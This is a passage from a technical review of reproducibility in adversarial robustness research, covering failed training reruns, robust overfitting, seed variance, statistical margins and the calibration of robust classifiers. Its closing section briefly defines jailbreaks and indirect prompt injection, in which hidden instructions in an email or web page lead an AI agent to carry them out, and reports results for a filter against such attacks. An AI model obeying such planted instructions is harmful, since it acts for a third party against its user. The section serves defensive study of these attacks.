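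A break doesn't always refute a paper's claim either. The benchmark compares accuracy under attack with clean accuracy, not with the accuracy the paper claimed. The PGD model of Mądry and colleagues, with 87.3% clean accuracy and 44.0% under AutoAttack, would pass by less than half a percentage point. A defense with the same clean accuracy that correctly reported 40% under attack would count as broken. Carlini and colleagues also warn that they may have used simplified versions or poor settings for some defenses, so a benchmark result may not hold for the original defense.

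## Training runs repeated by other groups

Most papers make a claim about a training recipe, and testing that claim requires training new networks with the recipe. Attacking a released network again, however strong the attack, tests only one set of weights. If a team trained ten networks, published the recipe and released only the best network, attacking that network would not show how the other nine turned out.

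### Robust models from recipes that others couldn't repeat

CURE and local linearity regularization (LLR), both from 2019, add a penalty that smooths the loss around each training image. CURE penalises sharp curves in the loss, and LLR penalises departures from a straight-line approximation. Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, wanted to compare a related method with both, but they could not reproduce CURE's published results with either the public code or their own. For LLR, they cite a failed reproduction attempt by another group, Yang and colleagues.

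The released models hold up much better. CURE's best reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 41.4% under 20-step PGD, and the CURE model on RobustBench scores 38.50% under AutoAttack. LLR's reported score was 54.2%, and its leaderboard model scores 52.84%. Drops that small are normal when AutoAttack replaces PGD. Both teams did train robust networks, so the doubt is about whether other groups can reproduce the training. Ma and colleagues don't give the scores of their failed reruns, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

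The SOAR paper's own method, also called SOAR, averaged 56.1% under 20-step PGD over three training runs of a small network, 13 points above adversarial training. Under one of AutoAttack's four attacks, it fell to 18.3%, while adversarial training scored 39.0%. Repeating the training had not revealed the weakness because every run was tested with the same weak attack.

### A rerun that fell 3.7 points short

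Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 CIFAR-10 models, using more than 10,000 GPU hours, to find out which choices matter most for robustness. They varied the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and the size of the network, from 36 million to 266 million parameters. They trained some of the models with an extra million synthetic images.

One combination was meant to match a recipe from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), by Sven Gowal and colleagues. It trains the largest network for 400 epochs with TRADES and ten attack steps, and keeps a running average of the weights. The original scored 63.58%, and the rerun scored 59.92%. None of the 320 models scored above 60.14%.

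The amount of synthetic data explains none of the gap. Gowal and colleagues trained the 63.58% model on one million synthetic images, and the rerun used the million images they had released. The leaderboard lists the original recipe with 100 million synthetic images, but it does not include the 63.58% model. With 100 million images and five times as many epochs, the same network reached 66.10%. The two setups are easy to confuse because a smaller network trained on 100 million images scored 63.38%.

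Chance is also unlikely to explain the shortfall. Gowal and colleagues trained a smaller network ten times without synthetic images and got 54.44%, plus or minus 0.39 points. The shortfall is more than nine times that spread. The original test was also slightly harsher, because it combined AutoAttack with a second set of attacks and used the lower score.

One documented difference is the activation function. Debenedetti and colleagues used GELU, which they say the original network used, but the original paper names Swish. The two functions have similar shapes, so this probably doesn't fully explain the different results. Debenedetti and colleagues checked their code carefully without finding the cause, and they suspect that the best recipes depend on fragile details.

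Other leaderboard entries suggest that the original score was no fluke and that the rerun missed something. Another group trained the same large network with a million synthetic images and reached 63.35%. Two groups reached about 61% with a network one-seventh the size, which is better than the rerun did with the large one. These groups used their own training losses, so they did not strictly repeat the recipe, but their results show that its score is achievable.

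The missing detail affected accuracy more than a large increase in computation would. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted a curve to their best models in which accuracy is proportional to the amount of computation raised to the power 0.01. On that curve, ten times as much computation raises an accuracy of 60% to only about 61.4%.

Nobody has settled the question with more runs, mainly because training takes so long. A single training run of the large network took over 16 days on a machine with four graphics processors, so ten runs with different seeds would occupy that machine for more than five months. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that this is why they have no confidence intervals.

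### Early stopping and robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, training for 200 epochs and cutting the learning rate (the size of each weight update) at epochs 100 and 150. Test accuracy under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the network kept improving on altered training images. Rice and colleagues call this *robust overfitting*. Most ordinary networks, by contrast, keep improving as training goes on, or at least don't get worse.

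The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. The table gives percentage accuracy under attack at the best point in training and at the end.

| Dataset | L∞, best | L∞, end | L2, best | L2, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 61.0 | 54.4 | 74.8 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 43.2 | 37.5 |
| ImageNet | 37.3 | 14.5 | 37.0 | 5.2 |

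TRADES reported 56.6% accuracy under attack, which most researchers saw as a clear advance over plain adversarial training. That training run stopped soon after the learning rate fell. When Rice and colleagues reran TRADES for longer and tested it with the same kind of attack, its accuracy peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%. Plain adversarial training did just as well when stopped at its own peak, so much of the apparent gain had come from comparing an early TRADES model with a late model from plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping alone matches nearly all the improvements published up to then.

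They also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large weights and several ways of varying the training images. Only training on additional unlabelled images clearly beat early stopping, and its results varied widely from epoch to epoch.

The peak scores are slightly inflated because both teams used the test images, rather than separate validation images, to choose the best checkpoint. This flaw applies equally to both methods, so it barely affects the comparison. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that early stopping makes little difference once training uses plenty of generated images.

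### Training settings that papers rarely match

Early stopping is one of many training choices that differ between papers. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings behind 21 published methods. Training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs, batches held between 32 and 256 images, and learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3. *Weight decay*, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, varied by a factor of five.

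They then changed one setting at a time in plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Weight decay had the largest effect, and a slightly different value could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. Small values made the network learn faster but overfit sooner. The table shows other effects.

| Change | Network | Attack | Before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 512 instead of 128 | Wide ResNet-34-10 | PGD | 56.60 | 50.17 |
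| Same, with a higher learning rate to match | Wide ResNet-34-10 | PGD | 56.60 | 55.49 |
| Adam optimizer instead of standard SGD | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.51 | 44.04 |
| GELU instead of ReLU activation | ResNet-18 | PGD | 53.58 | 52.21 |
| Mild label smoothing (less than full confidence in the label) | Wide ResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 52.19 | 53.00 |

Effects of this size can reverse a ranking. If a new method adds three points but its developers use a weight decay that lowers the score by five, it will look worse than plain adversarial training with good settings. Pang and colleagues found a gap of about five points between two common setups, the one released with TRADES and the one Rice and colleagues used. The error can go in either direction, so some methods that look useless may only have been trained with poor settings.

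Pang and colleagues regained a little of TRADES's advantage by retraining it with better settings. Their leaderboard entry scores 54.39% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.42% for the plain, early-stopped model of Rice and colleagues on the same network. This lead of about one point is much smaller than TRADES first appeared to have. Pang and colleagues warn that their best settings may not carry over to other datasets or training methods.

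### Margin-based methods under one protocol

The cleanest remedy is to train every method in the same way. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, did this for two methods that try to enlarge each image's margin, its distance from the nearest decision boundary. The simpler method estimates the L∞ margin as

$$R(x)=\frac{z_y(x)-z_k(x)}{\big\|\nabla_x z_y(x)-\nabla_x z_k(x)\big\|_1}$$

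where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z_k that of its strongest rival. The numerator is the correct class's lead, and the denominator is how fast an attacker can reduce it. With a lead of 2 and a rate of 50, the estimated margin is 0.04, or about 10/255. Training penalises images whose margin is too small.

The more complex method, DyART, searches for the boundary with the FAB attack and calculates more accurately how the boundary moves when the weights change. Brooks and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with each method. They tuned the settings and used early stopping throughout, and they added parts of DyART to the simple method one by one. The accuracies below are percentages, with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

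| Training | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple margin penalty | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| Same, after a period of ordinary training | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| Same, with an exponential penalty on small margins | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| DyART, settings chosen for robustness | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |
| DyART, settings chosen for clean accuracy | 84.89 | 18.77 | 0.01 |

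The exponential penalty leads DyART by almost 16 points under APGD but has practically no robustness under AutoAttack. Brooks and colleagues still list the exponential penalty and the initial period of ordinary training among the elements that improve robustness, but that conclusion is based on the one attack those models partly resist.

The last two rows are for the same method, DyART, with different settings. A group that tuned it for clean accuracy would have reported that it fails completely.

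DyART scores 63.89% on RobustBench, but that model uses a much larger network and ten million synthetic images, which Brooks and colleagues deliberately left out. Their score of 33.24% is therefore not a failed replication. The study also has no adversarially trained VGG-16 for comparison, so it can't show whether DyART improves on standard adversarial training.

### What a change of seed does

Two runs of the same code differ if they start from different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training images. Minh Le and Phuong Cao measured how the seed affects certified robustness in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and ten to spot frost in NASA images of Mars, changing only the seed within each set. They then ran a leading verifier on 100 test images for each network,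 allowing up to five minutes per image to prove robustness.

The digit networks were almost equally accurate on clean images, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. At an L∞ budget of 0.007, their certified accuracy averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, and the best and worst seeds were 83 points apart. On the Mars images, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the budget. Le and Cao compare these figures with 11 papers on certified robustness, whose largest gains ranged from 2.0 to 9.9 points and none of which reported a confidence interval.

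This comparison is weaker evidence against the 11 papers than it appears, because Le and Cao used ordinary training, while papers on certified robustness generally train networks to be easy to certify. The spread also depends on the budget. Average certified accuracy on the digits fell from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so in that range a slight difference between two seeds produces a large difference in score. The study gives good reason to ask for several seeds, but it doesn't measure how much results vary between seeds under certified training.

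Le and Cao also checked whether seeds that scored well on some images scored well on others, by splitting the 100 images in half and comparing each network's two scores. For the digits, the correlation was at least 0.97, so the networks really differed in how many images the verifier could certify. For Mars, it fell as low as 0.31. With only 50 images in each half, chance alone can move a score by about seven points, which may explain much of the low correlation for Mars.

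For adversarial training, the spread between runs is usually far smaller. The ten runs by Gowal and colleagues varied by about 0.4 points, and repeated runs of the multi-norm methods varied by 0.2 to 0.8. But in the TRADES experiments on gradient masking, some seeds produced models about half as robust as others, so a standard deviation calculated from a few good runs can fail to reflect a rare failure.

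### Margins of error and the size of published gains

Even without any change of seed, a score is uncertain because the test set is a sample. For a model with accuracy p on n test images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of sampling error is ±0.9 percentage points on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, ±2.8 points on 1,000 images and ±9 points on 100.

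Suppose model A scores 70% and model B 71% on the same 10,000 images. Treating the two scores as independent gives a margin of about 1.3 points for the difference, so B's lead could be chance. But the models faced the same images, and most images are easy for both or too hard for both. Only the images on which they disagree carry information about which is better. If A alone gets b images right and B alone gets c right, the margin for the difference is

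$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If, out of 10,000 images, only A is right on 250 and only B on 350, the difference is still one point, but the margin shrinks to 0.5, so B is better under that attack. On 1,000 images with the same proportions, the margin would be 1.5 points, too wide to tell which is better. This calculation needs the results for each image, which a table of percentages doesn't provide.

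The paired margin applies to two trained models. Comparing two training recipes adds uncertainty from the random seed, which more test images won't remove. If each recipe's results have a standard deviation of 0.39 points across runs, as in the ten runs above, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of 0.55 points and a 95% margin of about 1.1 points. Averaging five runs of each recipe cuts that margin to roughly half a point.

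With the same spread, the best of ten runs is on average 0.6 points above the recipe's true mean. If a team compares that run with a single run of the baseline, its recipe will appear 0.6 points better on average, even if the two recipes are equally good.

Many published gains are no larger than these margins. The seven best RobustBench entries that use a Wide ResNet-34-10 without extra or synthetic data, dated 2020 to 2024, score 56.17%, 56.26%, 56.94%, 57.09%, 57.30%, 57.81% and 58.04%. Neighbouring scores differ by at most 0.7 points, and only five or six of the 21 possible pairs differ by more than the 1.1-point margin for single runs. The top entries are probably more robust than the bottom ones, but the order within the group is largely uncertain, and differences in weight decay or batch size add to that uncertainty.

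Larger gains replicate much more reliably. Adding a million synthetic images raised the robust accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' smaller network by 6.3 points, from 54.44% to 60.73%. Two other groups reached about 61% with the same network and number of synthetic images. Debenedetti and colleagues couldn't match the larger network's exact score, but they also found synthetic data to be one of the three most important factors in their 320 runs.

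### Rerunning the verification tools

Software problems sometimes hinder replication, as they did for most of the defenses that Carlini and colleagues tried to run. *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis* (Moulton, McCully and Hastings, 2024) describes an attempt to repeat a survey of certified robustness using VeriGauge, the toolkit that the survey's authors had released.

The installation script pointed to outdated packages. The code needed an old version of TensorFlow, which needed an old version of Python, and neither worked with current graphics drivers. The team found an older computer with the same model of graphics card as the original study. The program then ran out of memory. After the team added 64 gigabytes of swap space on disk, the program tried to reserve 18.5 gigabytes on the graphics card, which had eight. Eventually, 16 of the tests ran more or less successfully.

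Moulton and colleagues compare five of their results with the published ones. Three agree to within a point, but one fell from 83.27% to 78% and another from 35.87% to 28%. Moulton and colleagues treat these gaps as evidence of poor reproducibility. But all the new figures are whole percentages, which suggests that each comes from about 100 images. The margin of error would then be eight or nine points, enough to cover both gaps. All five figures measure accuracy on clean images, so they don't test any of the survey's robustness results. The case study is therefore weak evidence that the survey's numbers were wrong, though it is good evidence that research software ages quickly.

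### A replication that succeeded

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples exist partly because networks rely on *non-robust features*: patterns that really do help predict the label but that people can't see and an attacker can easily change. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the main experiments on CIFAR-10. The best known works as follows:

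1. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and pick another class at random, say "ship".
2. Alter the photograph slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a ship. To a person it still shows a dog.
3. Label it "ship", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures, and test it on normal photographs with correct labels.

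The new network classified 62.0% of the normal photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned from the invisible changes, since the visible content didn't match the labels. In a harder version, the new label was always the next class in the list, so a network that learned from the visible content would get normal photographs systematically wrong. Accuracy was still 33.4%.

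Crawford and colleagues also confirmed a 2019 finding by Preetum Nakkiran that limits the theory. An attacker can build altered images that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. New networks trained on such images scored only 11.3% and 7.8% in the two versions of the experiment, so these changes contain almost nothing that helps classify normal photographs.

The rerun only partly confirmed another of the original claims. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a "robust" training set, and reported that ordinary training on it gives a model some robustness. In the rerun, a model trained this way kept 42.2% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on the original photographs. At the standard budget of 8/255, the model trained on the robust set kept only 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. These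 figures come from a single type of PGD attack, so stronger attacks could lower them. Two earlier groups found the same shortfall, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one training run.

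## Whether adversarial training improves calibration

A classifier gives a confidence with each answer, usually the probability it assigns to its top class. Some papers report that adversarial training makes these confidences more trustworthy, even on unattacked images. Groups that checked this on different models got opposite results, partly because they used different measures.

### What calibration error measures

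A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The most common measure of how far a model falls short is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort N predictions into K groups by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_k)-\mathrm{conf}(B_k)\big|$$

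Here |B_k| is the number of predictions in group k, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. Studies often use 15 groups, but three are enough for an example with 100 predictions.

| Group | Predictions | Average confidence, % | Accuracy, % | Gap, points | Share of ECE, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 50 | 95 | 90 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Medium confidence | 30 | 75 | 60 | 15 | 4.5 |
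| Low confidence | 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 2.0 |

The ECE is 9.0%. The model is overconfident in the first two groups and underconfident in the third, and the formula counts both as errors. Its average confidence is 80% and its overall accuracy is 75%, so comparing only these averages would give a gap of 5 points.

Overconfidence is therefore only one kind of miscalibration. Lowering every confidence will remove it, but lowering them too far makes the model underconfident. For an accurate model, underconfidence can also be much larger than overconfidence. A model that is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most 5 percentage points on average, because confidence can't exceed 100%. With ten classes, the top class always gets at least 10%, so the same model can be underconfident by as much as 85 points.

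A low ECE doesn't make the confidences useful, either. A model that reports 75% confidence for every image and is right 75% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for a miscalibrated model is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, the temperature T, before converting them to probabilities:

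$$p_c=\frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

If the logits for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 66.5% at temperature T = 1, 50.6% at T = 2 and 86.7% at T = 0.5. Changing T doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

Developers choose the temperature T using labelled examples, either by maximising the probability the model gives to the correct labels or by trying many values and keeping the one with the lowest ECE. The model was overconfident if the best T is above 1 and underconfident if it is below 1.

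Temperature scaling tunes only one number, so it is a natural baseline for claims that adversarial training improves calibration. If a robust model's calibration advantage disappears once both models use their best temperature, developers could have had the same benefit by tuning the ordinary model's temperature.

### Images that are easy to attack

One reason to expect a link comes from models that were not adversarially trained. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) used one such network each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and searched for the smallest L2 change to each test image that altered the network's prediction. They then ranked the images by the size of that change and split them into ten equal groups.

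Confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. The gap was generally widest for the images easiest to attack and close to zero for the hardest. These easily attacked images lie near a decision boundary, where a model should be unsure, but the networks were often confident. ImageNet was a partial exception, since the networks were fairly well calibrated on its most easily attacked images.

Qin and colleagues used this pattern to improve calibration through *label smoothing*, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target is 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others. Their method sets a separate strength for each robustness group and increases it whenever the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy on the matching group of validation images. It calibrated models better than earlier forms of label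 smoothing, particularly on data unlike the training set.

But the method uses attacks only to sort the images and never trains on altered ones. The study therefore links vulnerability and miscalibration across images within one model, but doesn't test whether making the whole model more robust improves its calibration.

### Corrupted images

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, tested adversarially trained models on images with blur, noise, fog and other everyday damage instead of attacks. They trained a ResNet-18 with many perturbation limits and chose the limit that gave the best accuracy on corrupted images. For L∞ training on CIFAR-10, this was 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit.

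| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | ECE, corrupted | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 16.6 | 11.3 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 93.3 | 82.7 | 10.8 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 10.5 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 86.6 | 47.5 | 10.0 | – |
| ImageNet-100, L∞ | 86.5 | 47.7 | 12.4 | – |
| ImageNet-100, L2 | 86.3 | 48.4 | 9.4 | – |

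On CIFAR-10, adversarial training still improves calibration after temperature scaling. Kireev and colleagues fitted each model's temperature on clean images only, and the adversarially trained models remained better calibrated on corrupted images by about five points.

Their general claim that adversarial training substantially improves calibration is stronger than the ImageNet-100 results support, since L∞ training raised the ECE by 2.4 points and L2 training lowered it by only 0.6.

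Accuracy may explain the difference. If a model is overconfident on corrupted images, classifying more of them correctly narrows the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, even when its confidence stays the same. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by more than eight points on CIFAR-10 but by less than one on ImageNet-100. The benefit might then come from classifying corrupted images more accurately rather than from lower confidence.

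On CIFAR-10, ECE kept falling as the L∞ budget grew. But at 8/255, the standard budget for robustness, accuracy on corrupted images was 73.8%, slightly lower than with ordinary training. Kireev and colleagues note that a model can reach perfect calibration by giving every class the same probability, so a lower ECE has little value without a gain in accuracy.

### Leaderboard models on clean images

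Models adversarially trained at the standard budget tend to be underconfident on clean images. Croce and colleagues found that L∞ models in the RobustBench collection had an average expected calibration error of 21% on CIFAR-10, compared with 4% for an ordinary model. Most of the robust models were best calibrated at a temperature below 1, which means they were underconfident. Only the ordinary model and a model trained to enlarge its margins were overconfident.

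The highest ECE was 70%, for the hypersphere embedding model that did unusually well against held-out attacks. It is right on about 85% of clean images, so its average confidence must be close to 15%, just above the 10% minimum for ten classes. Temperature scaling removed much, but not all, of the calibration gap between robust and ordinary models. Some L2 models were better calibrated than the ordinary model before scaling but not after.

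Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, used the same leaderboard but seemingly reached the opposite conclusion. They paired each of 71 robust models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with an ordinary model of the same architecture, then compared the pairs on clean images and on images attacked with PGD or Square Attack.

The study reports that robust models were consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated, especially on clean data. Both can be true because the study defines overconfidence as a model's average confidence on the answers it gets wrong. Suppose an ordinary model is right on 95% of images, with 99% confidence when right and 70% when wrong. Its overconfidence is 70%, but its overall confidence of 97.6% is less than three points above its accuracy. Suppose a robust model is right on 85% of images, with 65% confidence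 when right and 40% when wrong. Its overconfidence is only 40%, but its overall confidence is about 61%, which is 24 points below its accuracy.

The study reports an average ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images of 67.4% for ordinary models and 18.9% for robust ones. These figures seem to support a much stronger claim, but the first can't be an ECE in the usual sense if ordinary models are overconfident, as the study reports. Most of them have a clean accuracy of about 95%, which limits the ECE of an overconfident model to about 5%. Grabinski and colleagues define the error in a general form that can give extra weight to the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy, which may explain the 67.4%. Their figure for robust models is close to RobustBench's 21%. If RobustBench's 4% is right for ordinary models, robust models are the worse calibrated group on clean CIFAR-10 images.

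Some of the ordinary models were also weak for their size. One large network reached 87.9% clean accuracy with ordinary training, while a robust version trained with extra data reached 91.1%. Data or training settings may therefore explain part of the difference within such pairs.

The evidence is better on a related question, whether confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It is 1 if every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, 0.5 if confidence carries no information, and below 0.5 if the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

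| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The ordinary networks do slightly better than the adversarially trained ones on clean images. Under PGD, the ordinary networks' confidence is misleading. This is expected, because PGD keeps raising the loss after the first mistake and so pushes the model towards certainty in a wrong class. Adversarial training fixes this failure, so on this measure it helps users a lot if they are worried about attacks, but not if they only see clean images.

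### A replication with more architectures

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured nine properties of 326 published ImageNet models, including calibration and robustness to attack. In their main comparison of robust and ordinary models, adversarial training seemed to make calibration worse. Because Grabinski and colleagues had found the opposite, they repeated the earlier comparison on three similar networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a Wide ResNet). There, the adversarially trained versions were better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.0876 compared with 0.2722 for the ordinary versions.

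The average ECE of 0.2722 is oddly high, though. An overconfident model's ECE cannot exceed its error rate, which is 24% for the ResNet-50 in this collection. An ordinary ResNet-152 has an ECE of only 0.05 in the same study. The average covers just three networks, so one outlier could account for much of it.

The main comparison used 11 pairs covering more kinds of network. These included two of the ResNets, but most were vision transformers or ConvNeXt models, a newer convolutional design. Calibration error in this set was higher for adversarially trained models (0.0068) than for ordinary ones (0.0056).

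These numbers are on a different scale from the 0.2722 because each is the geometric mean of the ECE and a second error, which measures the gap separately for each class. With 1,000 classes, nearly all the probabilities are close to zero, and so are most of the gaps. For example, the geometric mean of an ECE of 0.05 and a class-by-class error of 0.0006 is about 0.0055.

The relative rise is about a fifth, but the evidence for it is weak. Its p-value is between 0.1 and 0.2, so if there were no real difference, chance would produce one at least this large 10% to 20% of the time, and the usual threshold is 5%. The 11 pairs also contain only nine different ordinary networks, because two appear twice with different robust versions. An appendix states that adversarial training impairs calibration across a broad set of models, but the main text describes this only as a trend.

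Hesse and colleagues attribute the conflict to the choice of models, and both results can be true. Suppose adversarial training takes an older network from 76% accuracy and 88% confidence to 64% accuracy and 60% confidence. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 4. Now suppose it takes a newer network from 82% accuracy and 78% confidence to 75% accuracy and 64% confidence. The gap grows from 4 points to 11. In both cases, training lowers confidence more than accuracy, which improves calibration if the model was overconfident but worsens it if the model was already underconfident.

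This explanation fits the underconfidence on RobustBench, but the study can't confirm it because its calibration measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The results may also conflict partly because they are based on two different measures, plain ECE and the combined one.

Across all 326 models, the rank correlation between robustness and calibration error was 0.07, which is not statistically significant. Robustness to attack is therefore a poor guide to calibration for choosing among published networks. The correlation is little evidence about the effect of adversarial training, since most of the models were not adversarially trained.

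### Rejecting inputs with low confidence

Some developers want a model to have low confidence on attacked images so that the system can refuse to answer. David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele proposed this in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2020). As Grabinski and colleagues describe it, training pushes the model towards full confidence on clean images and towards equal probabilities for all classes on attacked ones. The system rejects any image on which the model's confidence is below a threshold. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so an ideal model would have 10% confidence on an attacked image, and a 50% threshold would reject it. The hope is that confidence also drops under kinds of attack not used in training.

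The model's low confidence on attacked images is a signal to reject them, not an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Despite the name, this is therefore not calibration in the ECE sense. If the model's top class is still correct for half of the attacked images while its confidence is 10%, its ECE on those images is 40%.

A fair attack must also raise the confidence of a wrong class above the rejection threshold. AutoAttack is not designed for this, since it counts an attack as successful as soon as the prediction changes.

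Results for standard adversarially trained models give some reason for caution about unseen attacks. Grabinski and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence could separate clean images it classified correctly from attacked images it misclassified. Under PGD, this worked for robust models and failed completely for ordinary ones. Under Square Attack, which differs from the attacks used in training, ordinary models did almost as well as robust ones on average. Square Attack also stops once the label flips, so its images tend to lie near a decision boundary, where low confidence makes them easy to reject, whereas an attacker who knew about the threshold would keep going. None of these models used the method of Stutz and colleagues, so the results are evidence about rejection in general, not about how well their version works.

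### Miscalibration that looks like robustness

Miscalibration can also distort the robustness score. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) showed this with text classifiers, which attackers try to fool by swapping words or altering characters. Many of these attacks change a word, check whether the model's probability for its answer drops, and keep the changes that lower it. If the model reports almost 100% confidence for every input, the attack can't identify which changes are useful, which is a form of gradient masking.

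They demonstrated the effect by lowering the temperature of an ordinary model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. This changed none of its predictions, so the model was as vulnerable as before, yet its accuracy under attack nearly tripled. The table gives accuracy in % under PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms.

| Model | No attack | Attacked directly | Attacked after temperature correction |
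|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96 | 20.42 | – |
| Same model at a very low temperature | 88.96 | 59.29 | 20.45 |
| Ordinary training with gradient normalization | 88.56 | 53.03 | 21.36 |
| DDi adversarial training | 87.90 | 61.07 | 23.08 |
| PGD adversarial training | 88.24 | 26.70 | – |
| PGD training with gradient normalization | 88.59 | 64.45 | 25.20 |

The same thing can happen by accident. DDi, a 2023 form of adversarial training that had shown promising results on images, appeared to add more than 40 points of robustness. Raina and colleagues traced this to gradient normalization, which rescales the gradients during training and leaves the model almost 100% confident in every prediction. After the correction, less than three points of the gain remained. In the PGD rows, adding gradient normalization also seemed to more than double robust accuracy, but the corrected score was slightly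 below that of PGD training without it.

To make the correction, the attacker fits a temperature on labelled examples, applies it to a copy of the model and searches for altered texts on that copy. The attacker then tests those texts on the unmodified model, so the result still applies to the system the developer released.

Ordinary temperature scaling exposed the overconfident models but not an extremely underconfident one. With its confidence held near 50%, the minimum for two classes, the film-review model scored 32.2% under a character-level attack, up from 20.1% at its normal temperature. Ordinary scaling lowered the score only to 31.5%, while searching directly for the temperature at which the attack worked best lowered it to 22.0%. That search is slower and needs many more queries, so Raina and colleagues recommend ordinary temperature scaling as the minimum for every robustness test.

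Standard image tests are partly protected from this problem because AutoAttack's DLR loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, but tests with text attacks that rely on changes in probability are not.

Raising the temperature during training can bring real gains in robustness. A high training temperature pulls the class probabilities together, so the network has to push its logits further apart to compensate. Raina and colleagues suggest that this moves texts away from the decision boundary. Training at T = 200 raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 21.4% to 31.5% and lowered clean accuracy by one point. They measured both scores after temperature correction, so the gain is not an illusion created by miscalibration.

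## Adversarially trained language models

Developers use adversarial training to protect language models against two main threats. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets the model to produce content its developer has prohibited. In an *indirect prompt injection*, a third party hides instructions in something an AI agent reads for its user, such as an email or a web page, and the agent carries them out.

### Why text has no perturbation budget

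An altered image counts as a successful attack only if its true label stays the same, so researchers limit how much the attacker can change the image. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), Javier Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks don't need such a limit because harmful output is a failure whatever the prompt was, and that researchers therefore almost always leave the prompt unrestricted. Some also let the attacker retrain the model, which would make it trivial to defeat an image classifier.

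When attacks have no set budget, each family of attacks acts as a separate threat model, and protection against one may not extend to another. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested PromptGuard, a filter that screens what an agent reads. The filter reduced the success rates of two attack families from about 25% to zero, but that of a third only from 41.9% to 31.2%.

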